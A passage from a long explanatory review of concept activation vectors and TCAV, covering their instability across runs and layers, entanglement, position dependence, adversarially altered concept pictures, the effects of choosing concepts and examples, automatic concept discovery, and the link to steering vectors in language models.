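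The paper's main proposal is to set α separately for each picture, by dividing the picture's sensitivity by how much that sensitivity varies when the CAV is trained on new examples. If this variation follows a normal distribution and the user has no prior expectation, each picture contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. A sensitivity of 0.02 that typically varies by 0.2 contributes 0.54, while one that varies by 0.01 contributes 0.98. This handles uncertainty sensibly, but it doesn't resolve the older complaint that TCAV ignores how large an effect is, because with enough examples even a tiny positive sensitivity counts as almost 1.

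A test on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten classes of bird, used 40, 160 or 400 examples and retrained each CAV 250 times. The ordinary score was the most variable at every sample size. Its variance fell as the number of examples grew, though more slowly than 1/N, so the plateau in the other experiments isn't universal. The smooth scores ranked the concepts almost exactly as the ordinary scores did, so both gave much the same answer about which attributes matter most.

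The bird test also shows that more data doesn't always reduce error. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute can partly reflect species. Measured against a direction that weighted each species equally, the error of some smooth scores rose slightly as examples were added, because the extra examples gave a more precise estimate of a direction that partly reflected species.

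### One large contrast set or many small ones

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends that a user with, say, 2,000 random pictures split them into several sets of modest size, train a CAV on each, and average the scores, because the variance of an average of s independent runs falls as 1/s. Kim and colleagues' example code sets two runs, so averaging only halves the variance. If the user needs a stable vector instead of a stable score, the paper recommends training on one large set.

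*α-TCAV* recommends training a single CAV on all the examples, even for scores, because splitting them makes each CAV noisier and pulls the score towards 0.5. For example, if a picture's sensitivity, estimated from all 2,000 random pictures, would typically be two standard deviations above zero, its sign comes out right 98 percent of the time. Splitting the random pictures into ten sets makes the standard deviation for each set about 3.2 times as large, and the sign then comes out right only 74 percent of the time. The average of the ten runs varies less, but it is still centred on 0.74.

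The two recommendations can be reconciled. Averaging several runs makes sense for someone who keeps the ordinary score. The smooth score can reproduce the expected result of that averaging from one CAV, and its variance is about a third lower for a concept with no real effect. According to both papers, a single run of the ordinary score is a poor basis for a conclusion.

Adding random pictures also doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the choice of concept pictures. For the simple CAV that subtracts one set's average from the other's, the variance has two parts, one from each set. If a user starts with 50 pictures of each kind and both kinds vary equally, even unlimited random pictures would at most halve the total variance.

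### The same concept in different layers

A CAV belongs to one layer, but users usually want to know about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues therefore examined whether CAVs for the same concept in two layers can be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network between the two layers, so that an activation a in the earlier layer becomes f(a) in the later one. A vector v in the earlier layer and a vector w in the later one are consistent if, for every input,

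f(a + v) = f(a) + w

In words, stepping along v and then running f gives the same result as running f and then stepping along w.

This fails even when f is ReLU, a simple function used in many networks that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If v is a step of 2, no single w works for every a. When a is 3, the output rises from 3 to 5, so w has to be 2. When a is −1, the output rises from 0 to 1, so w has to be 1. When a is −4, the output stays at 0, so w has to be 0.

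Nicolson and colleagues prove a more general result for functions that have a slope everywhere. If w is the same for every a, then f must have the same slope at a + v as at a, so f is the sum of a linear part and a part that repeats exactly with every step of v. f could be purely linear, but networks need non-linear functions to compute anything complicated. They think it unlikely that a real network would contain a repeating part whose period matched a CAV.

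Exact consistency, however, is a much stricter condition than TCAV requires. Every number in the later layer must match for every input, whereas a TCAV score depends only on whether the class's logit goes up or down. Nicolson and colleagues also measured the difference between the two sides of the equation for stripes in ResNet-50. The difference was smaller for CAVs than for random directions, but some remained even when the researchers adjusted w to minimize it.

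They then checked how often the layers agree on whether a concept counts for or against a class. They took the share of layers in which the concept scores higher than random CAVs and rescaled it so that 1 means all the layers agree and 0 means they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5.

The average over 96 pairs of concepts and classes was 0.868 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It was 0.841 for a small network trained on Elements, a set of synthetic pictures that Nicolson and colleagues made for these tests. Each Elements picture contains four objects that vary in colour, shape and texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles".

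If each of the eight layers' results were a coin toss, the average would be about 0.27, so the layers agree far more than chance would explain. They split evenly in only 2.1 percent of ImageNet cases and 5.5 percent of Elements cases. But in 14 percent of the ImageNet cases and 23 percent of the Elements cases, the measure was 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority. In those cases, a user who tested only one layer could easily have reported the opposite result. Agreement between neighbouring layers of ResNet-50 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each block of layers adds to the previous block's output, and much of the content carries over.

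Results sometimes differed sharply between layers. In an Elements network, "cross" seemed to count towards the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93 percent accuracy in every layer tested. In ResNet-50, stripes appeared to count towards "tiger" and "leopard" in the last layer tested but to make no difference in earlier layers.

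Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different parts of a concept. They generated images that strongly activated the CAV for "car" in each layer. The images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable sections of cars for later ones. If their suggestion is right, two layers can give different scores without either being wrong, because one CAV represents boxes and the other represents cars. The practical remedy is to compute CAVs in several layers and draw no conclusion when their scores disagree.

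### When red comes with triangles

A direction named after one concept can also represent another. This is called entanglement. Nicolson and colleagues produced it deliberately by training networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all red objects were triangles and all triangles were red.

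The CAVs for red and triangle were not positively associated in the first network and had a small positive association in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained on different random pictures.

Next, Nicolson and colleagues computed scores for the class "striped triangles", which doesn't depend on colour. In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores in several layers, but in the second, red did too. The second network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably doesn't use red, and that red scored high only because its CAV overlaps with the one for triangle.

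The network could have a perfect record and still use red, because every red object in that version is a triangle. It could treat "striped and red" as a sign of a striped triangle and never be wrong on pictures that follow the same rule. A better test would be to show it striped red squares, which it never saw in training, and check whether it calls them striped triangles. The TCAV score would be high whether or not the network uses red, so it can't be used to tell.

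Even a slight overlap can give red a score as high as triangle's, because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect. Testing more layers doesn't prevent this if the overlap is present in all of them.

Concepts that exclude each other, such as red, green and blue, often had CAVs with negative cosine similarities. The CAV for red therefore also means "not green" and "not blue". Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents colours, but their example pictures may also contribute. Every object in a "red" picture was red, while the random pictures also contained green and blue objects, so the absence of green helps a classifier separate the two sets. The effect was weaker with six colours than with three. The researchers doubt that similar groups would appear in photographs, where concepts are seldom so neatly divided.

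They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any scores. In the ResNet-50 trained on photographs, the CAV for "sidewalk" was most similar to those for bicycle, road and hedge. The similarity to hedge makes sense because many of the example pictures show a hedge beside a path or road. But this check can only reveal overlap with concepts the user thought to include.

### Stripes on the left

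A CAV has separate weights for every position in the picture, so if the stripes in a user's example pictures are all on the left, it can represent "stripes on the left".

Nicolson and colleagues detect this by splitting the CAV into one piece per position and measuring each piece's length. Positions where the length is close to zero have almost no influence on the TCAV score. When the example pictures had stripes only in certain places, the longest pieces were in roughly the same places.

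They then trained a network on a version of Elements in which some classes depended on position, such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the CAVs for stripes on the left and triangles on the left had high scores, while the CAVs for the same concepts on the right often scored no differently from random ones. This is correct, since position matters for that class. So although the CAVs' dependence on position can mislead users who are unaware of it, it can also help them test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears.

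The effect also occurs with photographs. Nicolson and colleagues greyed out either the middle or the edges of the example pictures, and for some ImageNet classes, such as "anemone fish", the two versions of a concept had opposite effects. In preliminary results, scores for a vision transformer, an image classifier with a design borrowed from language models, also varied with position, but less than those for ResNet-50.

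When the concept wasn't tied to any position, the average over 30 CAVs was even across the picture, but each individual CAV gave more weight to some positions than others, in a pattern that changed with the random pictures. A single CAV may therefore favour one corner of the picture for reasons unrelated to stripes.

### Altered concept pictures

Barely noticeable changes to a set of concept pictures can also produce a very different CAV. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2022) changed each colour value in the pictures by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They used the network's gradients to choose changes that would give a picture of stripes an activation close to the average for 1,000 unrelated pictures. They kept the contrast sets the same.

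They measured the result with a version of the TCAV score that accounts for the size of the sensitivities. For stripes and zebras in GoogLeNet, this score was between 0.66 and 0.90 in four layers before the attack, and between 0.17 and 0.44 afterwards. Changes designed for one layer often worked in others. Pictures altered using GoogLeNet also lowered the scores in the classifier MobileNetV2 and in all but one of the tested parts of a vision transformer.

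The attack can also make an irrelevant concept look important. Brown and Kvinge altered pictures of corgis so that their activations resembled those of honeycomb textures, and "corgi" then seemed to matter for the class "honeycomb". One check that Kim and colleagues proposed was to generate an image that strongly activates the CAV. This would probably not have exposed such tampering. When Brown and Kvinge tried it on CAVs from altered pictures, the generated images had odd colours but still resembled the original concept.

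An attacker needs access to the concept pictures and a copy of the network or a similar one. This makes the attack a more realistic threat to shared collections such as Broden than to someone who gathers 30 pictures of their own. The attack exploits a weakness of the networks, which can respond very differently to pictures that look the same to people. TCAV is affected because it relies on pictures that look striped to people producing the network's usual activations for stripes.

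Random noise also lowered the scores for stripes, but the drop appears to have been large in only one of the four layers, where the score fell from 0.90 to 0.62. In the other three it fell by 0.08 or less. Noise also changed the results of a second method that Brown and Kvinge tested, which generates images to show what a neuron responds to and uses a CAV to steer those images towards a concept. They conclude from these two results that concept-based methods are brittle even without an attack.

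*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* describes an earlier remedy from Soni and colleagues in 2020. They made small adversarial changes to the concept examples and used the changed examples to fit the CAV, which gave more stable vectors.

### One vector for all layers

In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove the disagreement between layers by combining the CAVs from all layers. They first compress each layer's CAV to a common length. A network then brings the compressed vectors for the same concept closer together and moves them away from vectors made only from random pictures. Another network merges them into one global vector. To compute scores, they expand the global vector back into a CAV for each layer and run TCAV as usual.

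The scores varied much less between layers. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.218 to 0.019, and for "striped" it fell from 0.185 to 0.042. The improvement was smaller in a version of ResNet-50, where the scores had varied less to begin with, and the standard deviation for "dotted" fell from 0.063 to 0.046.

Much of this gain is expected, because He and colleagues train the merging network partly to minimise the variance of the scores across layers. A smaller spread shows that the training worked, but not whether the new scores are more accurate. If early layers represent boxes and later ones represent cars, the method may be removing real differences. However, He and colleagues also train the merged vector to stay close to the original CAVs, which limits how much it can change. They count the lower score for "dotted" for zebras in GoogLeNet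 as an improvement, but this relies on common sense about zebras. With ResNet-50, the global vectors for "striped" and "zigzagged" had the same average score for zebras, 0.597.

He and colleagues also tried Brown and Kvinge's attack, altering pictures of dots to resemble stripes in one layer of GoogLeNet. In that layer, the ordinary TCAV score of "dotted" for zebras rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the score from the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over all the layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the global one from 0.37 to 0.53. The global vector was harder to manipulate, but its average score still crossed 0.5, which would change a user's conclusion from dots counting against zebra to dots counting slightly towards it. The case study tested only one concept, one class and one attacked layer.

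### The case for keeping CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues think CAVs are still worth using despite inconsistency, entanglement and spatial dependence. The layers they tested agreed much more often than they disagreed, and an even split was rare. A user can check for all three problems without retraining the network, by computing CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts and plotting the CAV's length at each position. Entanglement can also be informative, since an unexpected similarity between two CAVs may reveal an association in the training data.

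This defence depends on people making the checks. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision, and almost none had examined how these properties affected their results. The few exceptions computed CAVs in more than one layer, which gives some protection against inconsistency but doesn't rule out entanglement or a dependence on position.

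## What goes wrong when people choose the concepts and the examples?

The stability tests mostly did not examine the user's choice of concept and example pictures. Even a perfectly stable CAV can measure something other than what its user intended.

### The case for letting users choose

Kim and colleagues designed TCAV for people with little or no training in machine learning. Suppose a doctor suspects that a skin-cancer classifier relies on the rulers that often appear beside moles in medical photographs. The doctor can collect about 30 pictures of rulers and test the trained network, even if its designers never thought about rulers. TCAV gives one number for a whole class, so nobody has to review explanations of individual pictures. If the doctor then has a narrower question, they can gather new pictures and test again. For attributes such as gender, suitable collections of pictures already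 exist.

The alternatives give users less control. Network Dissection and Net2Vec are limited to the concepts in Broden. Saliency maps need no examples, but the viewer has to guess which property of the highlighted pixels matters.

Kim and colleagues acknowledged that no such method would cover every human concept and suggested that future work might find concepts automatically. Been Kim, the lead author, later co-wrote several of the papers on what user-chosen concepts miss.

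### One network, two sets of pictures

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how much the example pictures matter by explaining one network twice. The network was trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They took their concept examples first from ADE20k, which has about 20,000 pictures, and then from Pascal, which has about 10,000. Both are parts of Broden, so researchers had been using them together as if they were one source.

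The first test used a simple method that predicts the network's output from a list of the objects in each picture. With the ADE20k dataset, the best predictors of "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. For "corn field", the best predictors were field, plant, sky and streetlight with ADE20k, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with Pascal.

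They then used Network Dissection to label 123 of the network's neurons. The labels from the two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, were very different for 60 of the neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix. One neuron was labeled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Both labels might have been right, since a neuron can respond to two things, but only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above the usual threshold for both.

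For TCAV, they fitted one CAV on each dataset for each of 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. They measured each CAV's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal, so the CAVs worked well on new pictures from their own dataset. But the average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08 (0.078 in the text and 0.087 in the table). The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock". Random directions in this 512-dimensional layer usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so for many of the concepts the two CAVs were hardly more alike than random vectors.

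A low cosine similarity doesn't prove that the two CAVs detect different things. Suppose two channels always respond together in photographs. One classifier might put all its weight on the first channel, giving the direction (1, 0), and another might put it all on the second, giving (0, 1). They would label every photograph identically, even though their directions are at right angles. It would be useful to compare two CAVs fitted to separate halves of ADE20k. If those were also nearly at right angles, the change of dataset would explain little of the difference.

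Two equally accurate CAVs for the same concept can still give opposite TCAV scores. If the gradient of the class's logit is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 for the first CAV and −1 for the second. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the last layer before the output, where the gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV scores would be 1 and 0.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the main cause is the difference between the two datasets' pictures. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5 percent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal lying on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. A defender of TCAV could reply that the examples define the concept, so different examples should give a different vector. That is consistent, but it means the user has learned about "the dogs in Pascal" and can't simply report a finding about dogs in general.

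### Choosing better examples

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training pictures, and they offer a way to measure the resemblance. They reset the network's last layer and retrained it on the new pictures to reproduce the network's original predictions. The original layer would match every prediction, so any mismatch comes from the pictures used for retraining. The retrained layer matched 75.7 percent of the original predictions with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. ADE20k was therefore the better choice for this network, though still a poor substitute for the training data. But few large collections have concept labels, so researchers can't be very selective.

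Users who gather their own pictures have more freedom, but they still have to decide what counts as an example. Pfau and colleagues point out that examples of "red" could be patches of plain colour or pictures of red objects. They recommend including equal numbers of pictures from each class, so that "red" doesn't come to mean "fire engine". If several sets are possible, they prefer the one for which the scores of random concepts vary least, because this makes a real effect easier to detect. This is a sensible way to choose the most sensitive test, but the chosen set may not be the one that best matches what the user means by "red".

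A probe can score well on new pictures without having learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to recognise horses and collected pictures without horses that it mistook for horses. They then trained a second probe with these mistakes as its "horse" examples, so it never saw a labelled horse. Across 148 concepts, the second probes identified the real concepts with 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the ordinary probes and 50 percent for guessing.

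The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which are different concepts from similar settings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on things that merely accompany the concept. The similarity probably overstates this reliance, because they chose the second probe's examples for scoring high on the first, which would make the two probes alike anyway. Some of the mistakes may also have shown real parts of the concept, such as a cow's legs. Even so, a probe can score 74 percent on a concept without having seen an example of it, so a CAV's 80 percent accuracy may come mostly from the background.

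### Explaining a bathroom by its toilet

An explanation that a network recognised a bathroom by its toilet and shower suggests that the network can recognise toilets and showers. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are used to explain. They trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the activations of a network trained on ImageNet. They scored these classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures that show the concept above those that don't, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is.

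The median score was 7.6 percent for the concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. They then took explanations of ten scenes from a method that breaks a prediction down into a weighted sum of concept vectors. "Bathroom" itself scored 43.3 percent, while all five of the concepts that explained it scored lower:

| Concept used to explain "bathroom" | Score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Toilet | 39.9 |
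| Shower | 18.8 |
| Countertop | 12.6 |
| Bathtub | 11.1 |
| Screen door | 9.6 |

The same was true of "kitchen", and each of the ten scenes had at least one explanatory concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn, and they recommend using only concepts easier to learn than the class.

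That recommendation is too strict. Combining several unreliable clues can produce a reliable conclusion. Suppose a network has five independent detectors for objects such as a toilet and a shower, and each is right 70 percent of the time. If bathrooms contain all five objects and other rooms contain none, a majority vote of the detectors identifies bathrooms correctly 84 percent of the time. "Bathroom" would then be easier to recognise than any of the objects, even though the network relies entirely on those objects to recognise it.

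The comparison also favours the classes, because training adjusted all of the scene network's layers to recognise scenes, while the concept classifiers could only use what was already in another network's activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried activations from a Places365 network and found no significant difference, but that network had not been trained on the concepts either. The gap was even wider for birds, with medians of 65.9 percent for species and 2.3 percent for attributes. The species scores came from a network trained on birds, while the attribute scores again came from ImageNet activations.

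A weaker version of the argument holds. If a classifier for "shower" is poor, it may have learned whatever usually surrounds a shower, such as tiles and a mirror. The explanation "bathroom, because of the shower" would then mean little more than "bathroom, because it looks like a bathroom". It therefore makes sense to require a concept classifier to be accurate and to detect the object rather than its surroundings, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than the classifier for the class.

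### How many concepts can people use?

Network Dissection and Net2Vec use all of the roughly 1,200 concepts in Broden. To find out how many concepts a person can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and marked the ones they could see. The computer calculated a score for each of four scenes from these marks, and participants then guessed which scene the network had chosen. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

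| Explanation | People | Concepts present that people marked | Median time per picture | Correct scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 25 | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the person's marks gave the highest score to the scene the network had chosen. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which perfect marks would have given the right scene, so every error came from a mistake in recognising concepts. Guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

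People took more time with longer lists and missed more of the concepts, but they chose the right scene about as often with 32 concepts as with 8. The main evidence for a limit of 32 is therefore what people said they preferred. When participants saw how accurate explanations of each length were, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that developers looking for faults in a network might accept longer lists.

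Ten example pictures worked almost as well as concept-based explanations, and in less time. The difference was only 3 to 5 percentage points, while the standard deviation between people was over 20 points in every group.

This objection matters less for TCAV than for methods that add up many concepts. A TCAV user typically asks about a few concepts and gets a separate score for each, so they don't have to combine 32 of them mentally. But a short list is more likely to leave out the concept that matters.

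### The cue nobody thought to test

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that probing can find only the concepts that researchers were already looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how serious this limitation is by building networks with a known fault. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a child's hand in the "pre-puberty" class, so that a network could learn to classify the image by the tag instead of the bones. In other versions, the cue was stripes or a blurred background. The researchers also used knee X-rays and dog photographs.

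To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to pictures the network had put in other classes. They called the network faulty if more than 85 percent of these pictures switched to the class associated with the cue, and normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every combination of cue and class.

When the concepts included the cue, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it seldom flagged a normal network as faulty. When the concepts were all ordinary medical ones, a statistical test could not distinguish the faulty networks' scores from the normal networks' scores. TCAV failed here even with a normal network for comparison, and an engineer who had only the faulty network would see nothing wrong in its scores.

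Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned half the groups about possible misleading cues. Warned participants who saw TCAV results gave the faulty network a median rating of 2 and the normal one 3. No other group clearly rejected the faulty network, including warned groups who saw saliency maps or the most influential training pictures. Participants who saw TCAV results without a warning were more cautious about the faulty network but did not reject it, giving it a median of 3 and the normal one 4.

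The study therefore supports Kim and colleagues' claim that TCAV is useful for testing a specific suspicion, at least if the cue is visible, but it does not support using TCAV as a general safety check. A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some methods may be effective after all.

### Letting the network suggest the concepts

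Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove the user's choice with a method called ACE. It starts with 50 pictures of one class, such as police vans, and works in four steps:

1. It cuts each picture into 15, 50 and then 80 segments, to capture whole objects, their parts and their textures.
2. It enlarges each segment to the size of a full picture and records the network's activation for it.
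3. It groups segments with similar activations, and discards the ones that fit poorly and the groups that come from only a few pictures.
4. It treats each remaining group as a concept set and calculates its TCAV score.

For police vans, the wheels and the police lettering scored high and the asphalt did not. For basketball, the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball, though few users would have thought to test jerseys first. Ghorbani and colleagues found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training pictures they checked. They also pasted segments from each class's top concepts onto blank pictures at random, and the network classified some pictures made from jerseys as basketball. This is better evidence than the TCAV score alone because it shows how the network classifies jerseys without the rest of the scene.

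ACE finds only concepts that it can cut out of a picture. It might well have found Adebayo and colleagues' hospital tag, which appeared in every picture of its class, but a cue that appears in only a few pictures would be lost in the third step. ACE can also produce near-duplicates. For one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, and Ghorbani and colleagues couldn't say whether the network also distinguishes them.

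People still have to name the groups. Thirty participants found the odd segment out 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than with hand-labelled concepts, so the groups were coherent. But when asked to describe a group in one word, an average of only 56 percent used its most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters because a network that responds to faces would behave differently from one that responds to people if an image showed someone from behind. In another study, *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), one participant rejected the label "curvy" and suggested "sinusoidal".

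Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues see one advantage in having to name concepts after discovering them. Researchers examine a discovered direction closely because they don't know what it represents, but they seldom question a direction that came with a label.

### Measuring what a set leaves out

ACE can rank the concepts it finds, but it can't tell whether they account for the network's decisions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a completeness score for this. They describe each part of a picture only by its dot products with the concept vectors, setting small values to zero. A small additional network learns to turn these numbers back into an activation, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from that. The score is

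completeness = (accuracy using only the concepts − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

For example, suppose a network that distinguishes 50 animals is 90 percent accurate, and chance is 2 percent. If the network is 68 percent accurate using only the concepts, the completeness is (68 − 2)/(90 − 2) = 66/88, or 0.75.

A missing concept can matter more than its own effect suggests. Suppose a lamp has two switches, and flipping either one always changes whether the lamp is on. Someone who can see only one switch can't predict the lamp any better than by guessing, so the completeness of that one concept is 0. With both switches, completeness is 1. The first switch's TCAV score would be about 0.5, which users read as no consistent effect, because moving it up turns the lamp on half the time and off the other half.

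Yeh and colleagues also searched for sets of concepts with high completeness, while encouraging each concept's closest examples to resemble one another. They tested the method on artificial pictures with 15 possible shapes, of which only 5 affected the labels. People who looked at the closest examples identified all 5 shapes, compared with an average of 3 for ACE, though only 8 people judged each method.

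On film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, but the network only had to decide whether a review was positive or negative, and a single well-chosen direction might have done nearly as well. The concepts were also hard to name. One consisted of direct insults such as "worst" and "awful", and another of strong praise. A third leaned positive, but its most common words included "movies", "like", "see" and "character", and Yeh and colleagues could only say that it seemed to be about the plot. They accept that a complete set can still make no sense to people, in which case the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

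A high completeness score may not show that the concepts are good. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, gradually replaced concepts with random ones and checked whether the scores fell as they should. Earlier measures, including completeness, failed this test. The small network that rebuilds the activation is probably part of the reason. If a layer has 512 numbers, 512 random directions will almost always contain enough information to recover all of them, even though the directions are meaningless. Kumar and Ahuja also point out that a person reading the explanation would have to do this rebuilding mentally.

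Their own measure adds up the concepts, weighted by stated importance, and compares the total with the network's output for every class. By this measure, many sets of concepts that look convincing to people reproduce the network's output poorly. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) prove when the contributions of individual concepts add up to the network's prediction, and bound the error when they don't. Such a guarantee would hold whatever names people gave the concepts.

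### Regular, irregular and absent

The contrast set is the choice users are least likely to think about, and Nicolson and colleagues show how much it can matter in a medical example. Yan and colleagues had used CAVs for skin-cancer diagnosis in 2023, but their dataset wasn't public, so Nicolson and colleagues trained a similar network to recognise melanoma, with an AUROC of 0.91. They took 12 medical concepts, such as regular and irregular streaks and blood vessels, from a collection labelled by experts. They added three that shouldn't affect a diagnosis: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

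With random pictures as the contrast set, the CAVs for the medical concepts were only 50 to 65 percent accurate, when guessing would give 50 percent. Nicolson and colleagues then switched to pictures that the experts had labelled "absent", for instance because no blood vessels were visible. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent, which a user might reasonably have accepted.

But the CAVs for opposite concepts were now often the most similar to each other. "Regular blood vessels" had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with "irregular blood vessels", and zero or less with every other concept. With random contrast pictures, this pattern disappeared. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the shared contrast set causes this similarity. If the contrast pictures for both CAVs show no visible vessels, both CAVs will point largely towards "visible vessels".

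Suppose the first number in an activation represents how visible the vessels are and the second how irregular they are. Pictures without vessels average (0, 0), regular vessels (2, −1) and irregular vessels (2, 1). Subtracting the "absent" average from each of the others gives the directions (2, −1) and (2, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6, although doctors treat the two as opposites. Contrasting regular vessels directly with irregular ones would give (0, −2), which contains only the distinction doctors care about. Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs make this direct contrast, though the distinction might be hard for a classifier to learn from 70 pictures of each.

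These problems did not show in the TCAV scores. The scores were similar with either contrast set, and for many of the medical concepts they agreed across layers. They were also high for irregular features in malignant cases, which fits medical knowledge, so a doctor checking them against expectations would probably have been reassured.

The CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were more accurate, at 80 to 90 percent, probably because these are visually simple. But the dark-border CAV mainly represented borders at the top of the picture. Adding flipped copies of the examples improved its accuracy but did little to correct the imbalance. The scores were weak evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners. Rulers appeared to make a malignant diagnosis more likely at one layer and less likely at another, so Nicolson and colleagues drew no conclusion. They judged that neither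 set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, because the ones trained with random contrast pictures were too inaccurate and the ones trained with "absent" pictures probably didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

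## How did concept directions come to be used in language models?

Researchers now change what a language model writes by adding concept directions to its activations while it runs. They call a direction used this way a steering vector. Steering vectors look much like CAVs, but the early steering papers mostly credit work on word vectors, image generators and linear probes rather than TCAV. Other research builds directly on TCAV, and the best-known examples study a chess program.

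Citations are imperfect evidence of descent. They show what researchers acknowledged, and a missing citation doesn't prove that they were unaware of a paper.

### The smile vector

A generative image model makes pictures instead of classifying them. It turns a fairly short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained such a model on faces and tried the arithmetic that had worked on the word vectors for "King" and "Queen". They took the latent vector for a smiling woman, subtracted the one for a woman with a neutral expression, and added the one for a man with a neutral expression. The model turned the result into a picture of a smiling man. The results were unstable when they used one example of each kind of face, but became consistent when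 they averaged the vectors of three.

They also tried to stop a model from drawing windows. They marked 52 windows in 150 generated images of bedrooms and fitted a linear classifier to predict, from the activations in one layer, whether a position showed a window. Then they switched off the 200 channels with positive weights. The model mostly stopped drawing windows and put other objects in their place. This experiment came two years before TCAV and already used a linear classifier's weights to decide how to change a network's activations.

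In *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015), Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues added a network that converts an existing photograph into a latent vector, which made it possible to edit real faces. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "eyeglasses". For each label, they subtracted the average vector of the faces without the attribute from the average vector of the faces with it. They warned that this method would have trouble with attributes that often occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. The difference of means later became a common way to compute steering vectors.

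*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) reports this problem in an online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them. Removing a smile also made the face look more masculine. In the CelebA dataset, men make up 35 percent of the smiling faces and 48 percent of the others. Suppose that smiling and being male each shift the latent vector by a fixed amount. The difference of means is then the smile shift minus 0.13 times the male shift, so subtracting it to remove a smile also adds 0.13 times the male shift. White duplicated some of the pictures until both groups had the same proportion of men, and the side effect disappeared.

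Balancing works only for attributes that have labels. White's vector for "blurry" also affected brightness, apparently because the labellers had marked dark pictures as blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he blurred a set of pictures artificially and subtracted the average vector of the originals from that of the blurred copies. The two sets showed the same faces in the same light, so almost everything except the blur cancelled out. Researchers use the same idea when they write pairs of nearly identical prompts for a language model.

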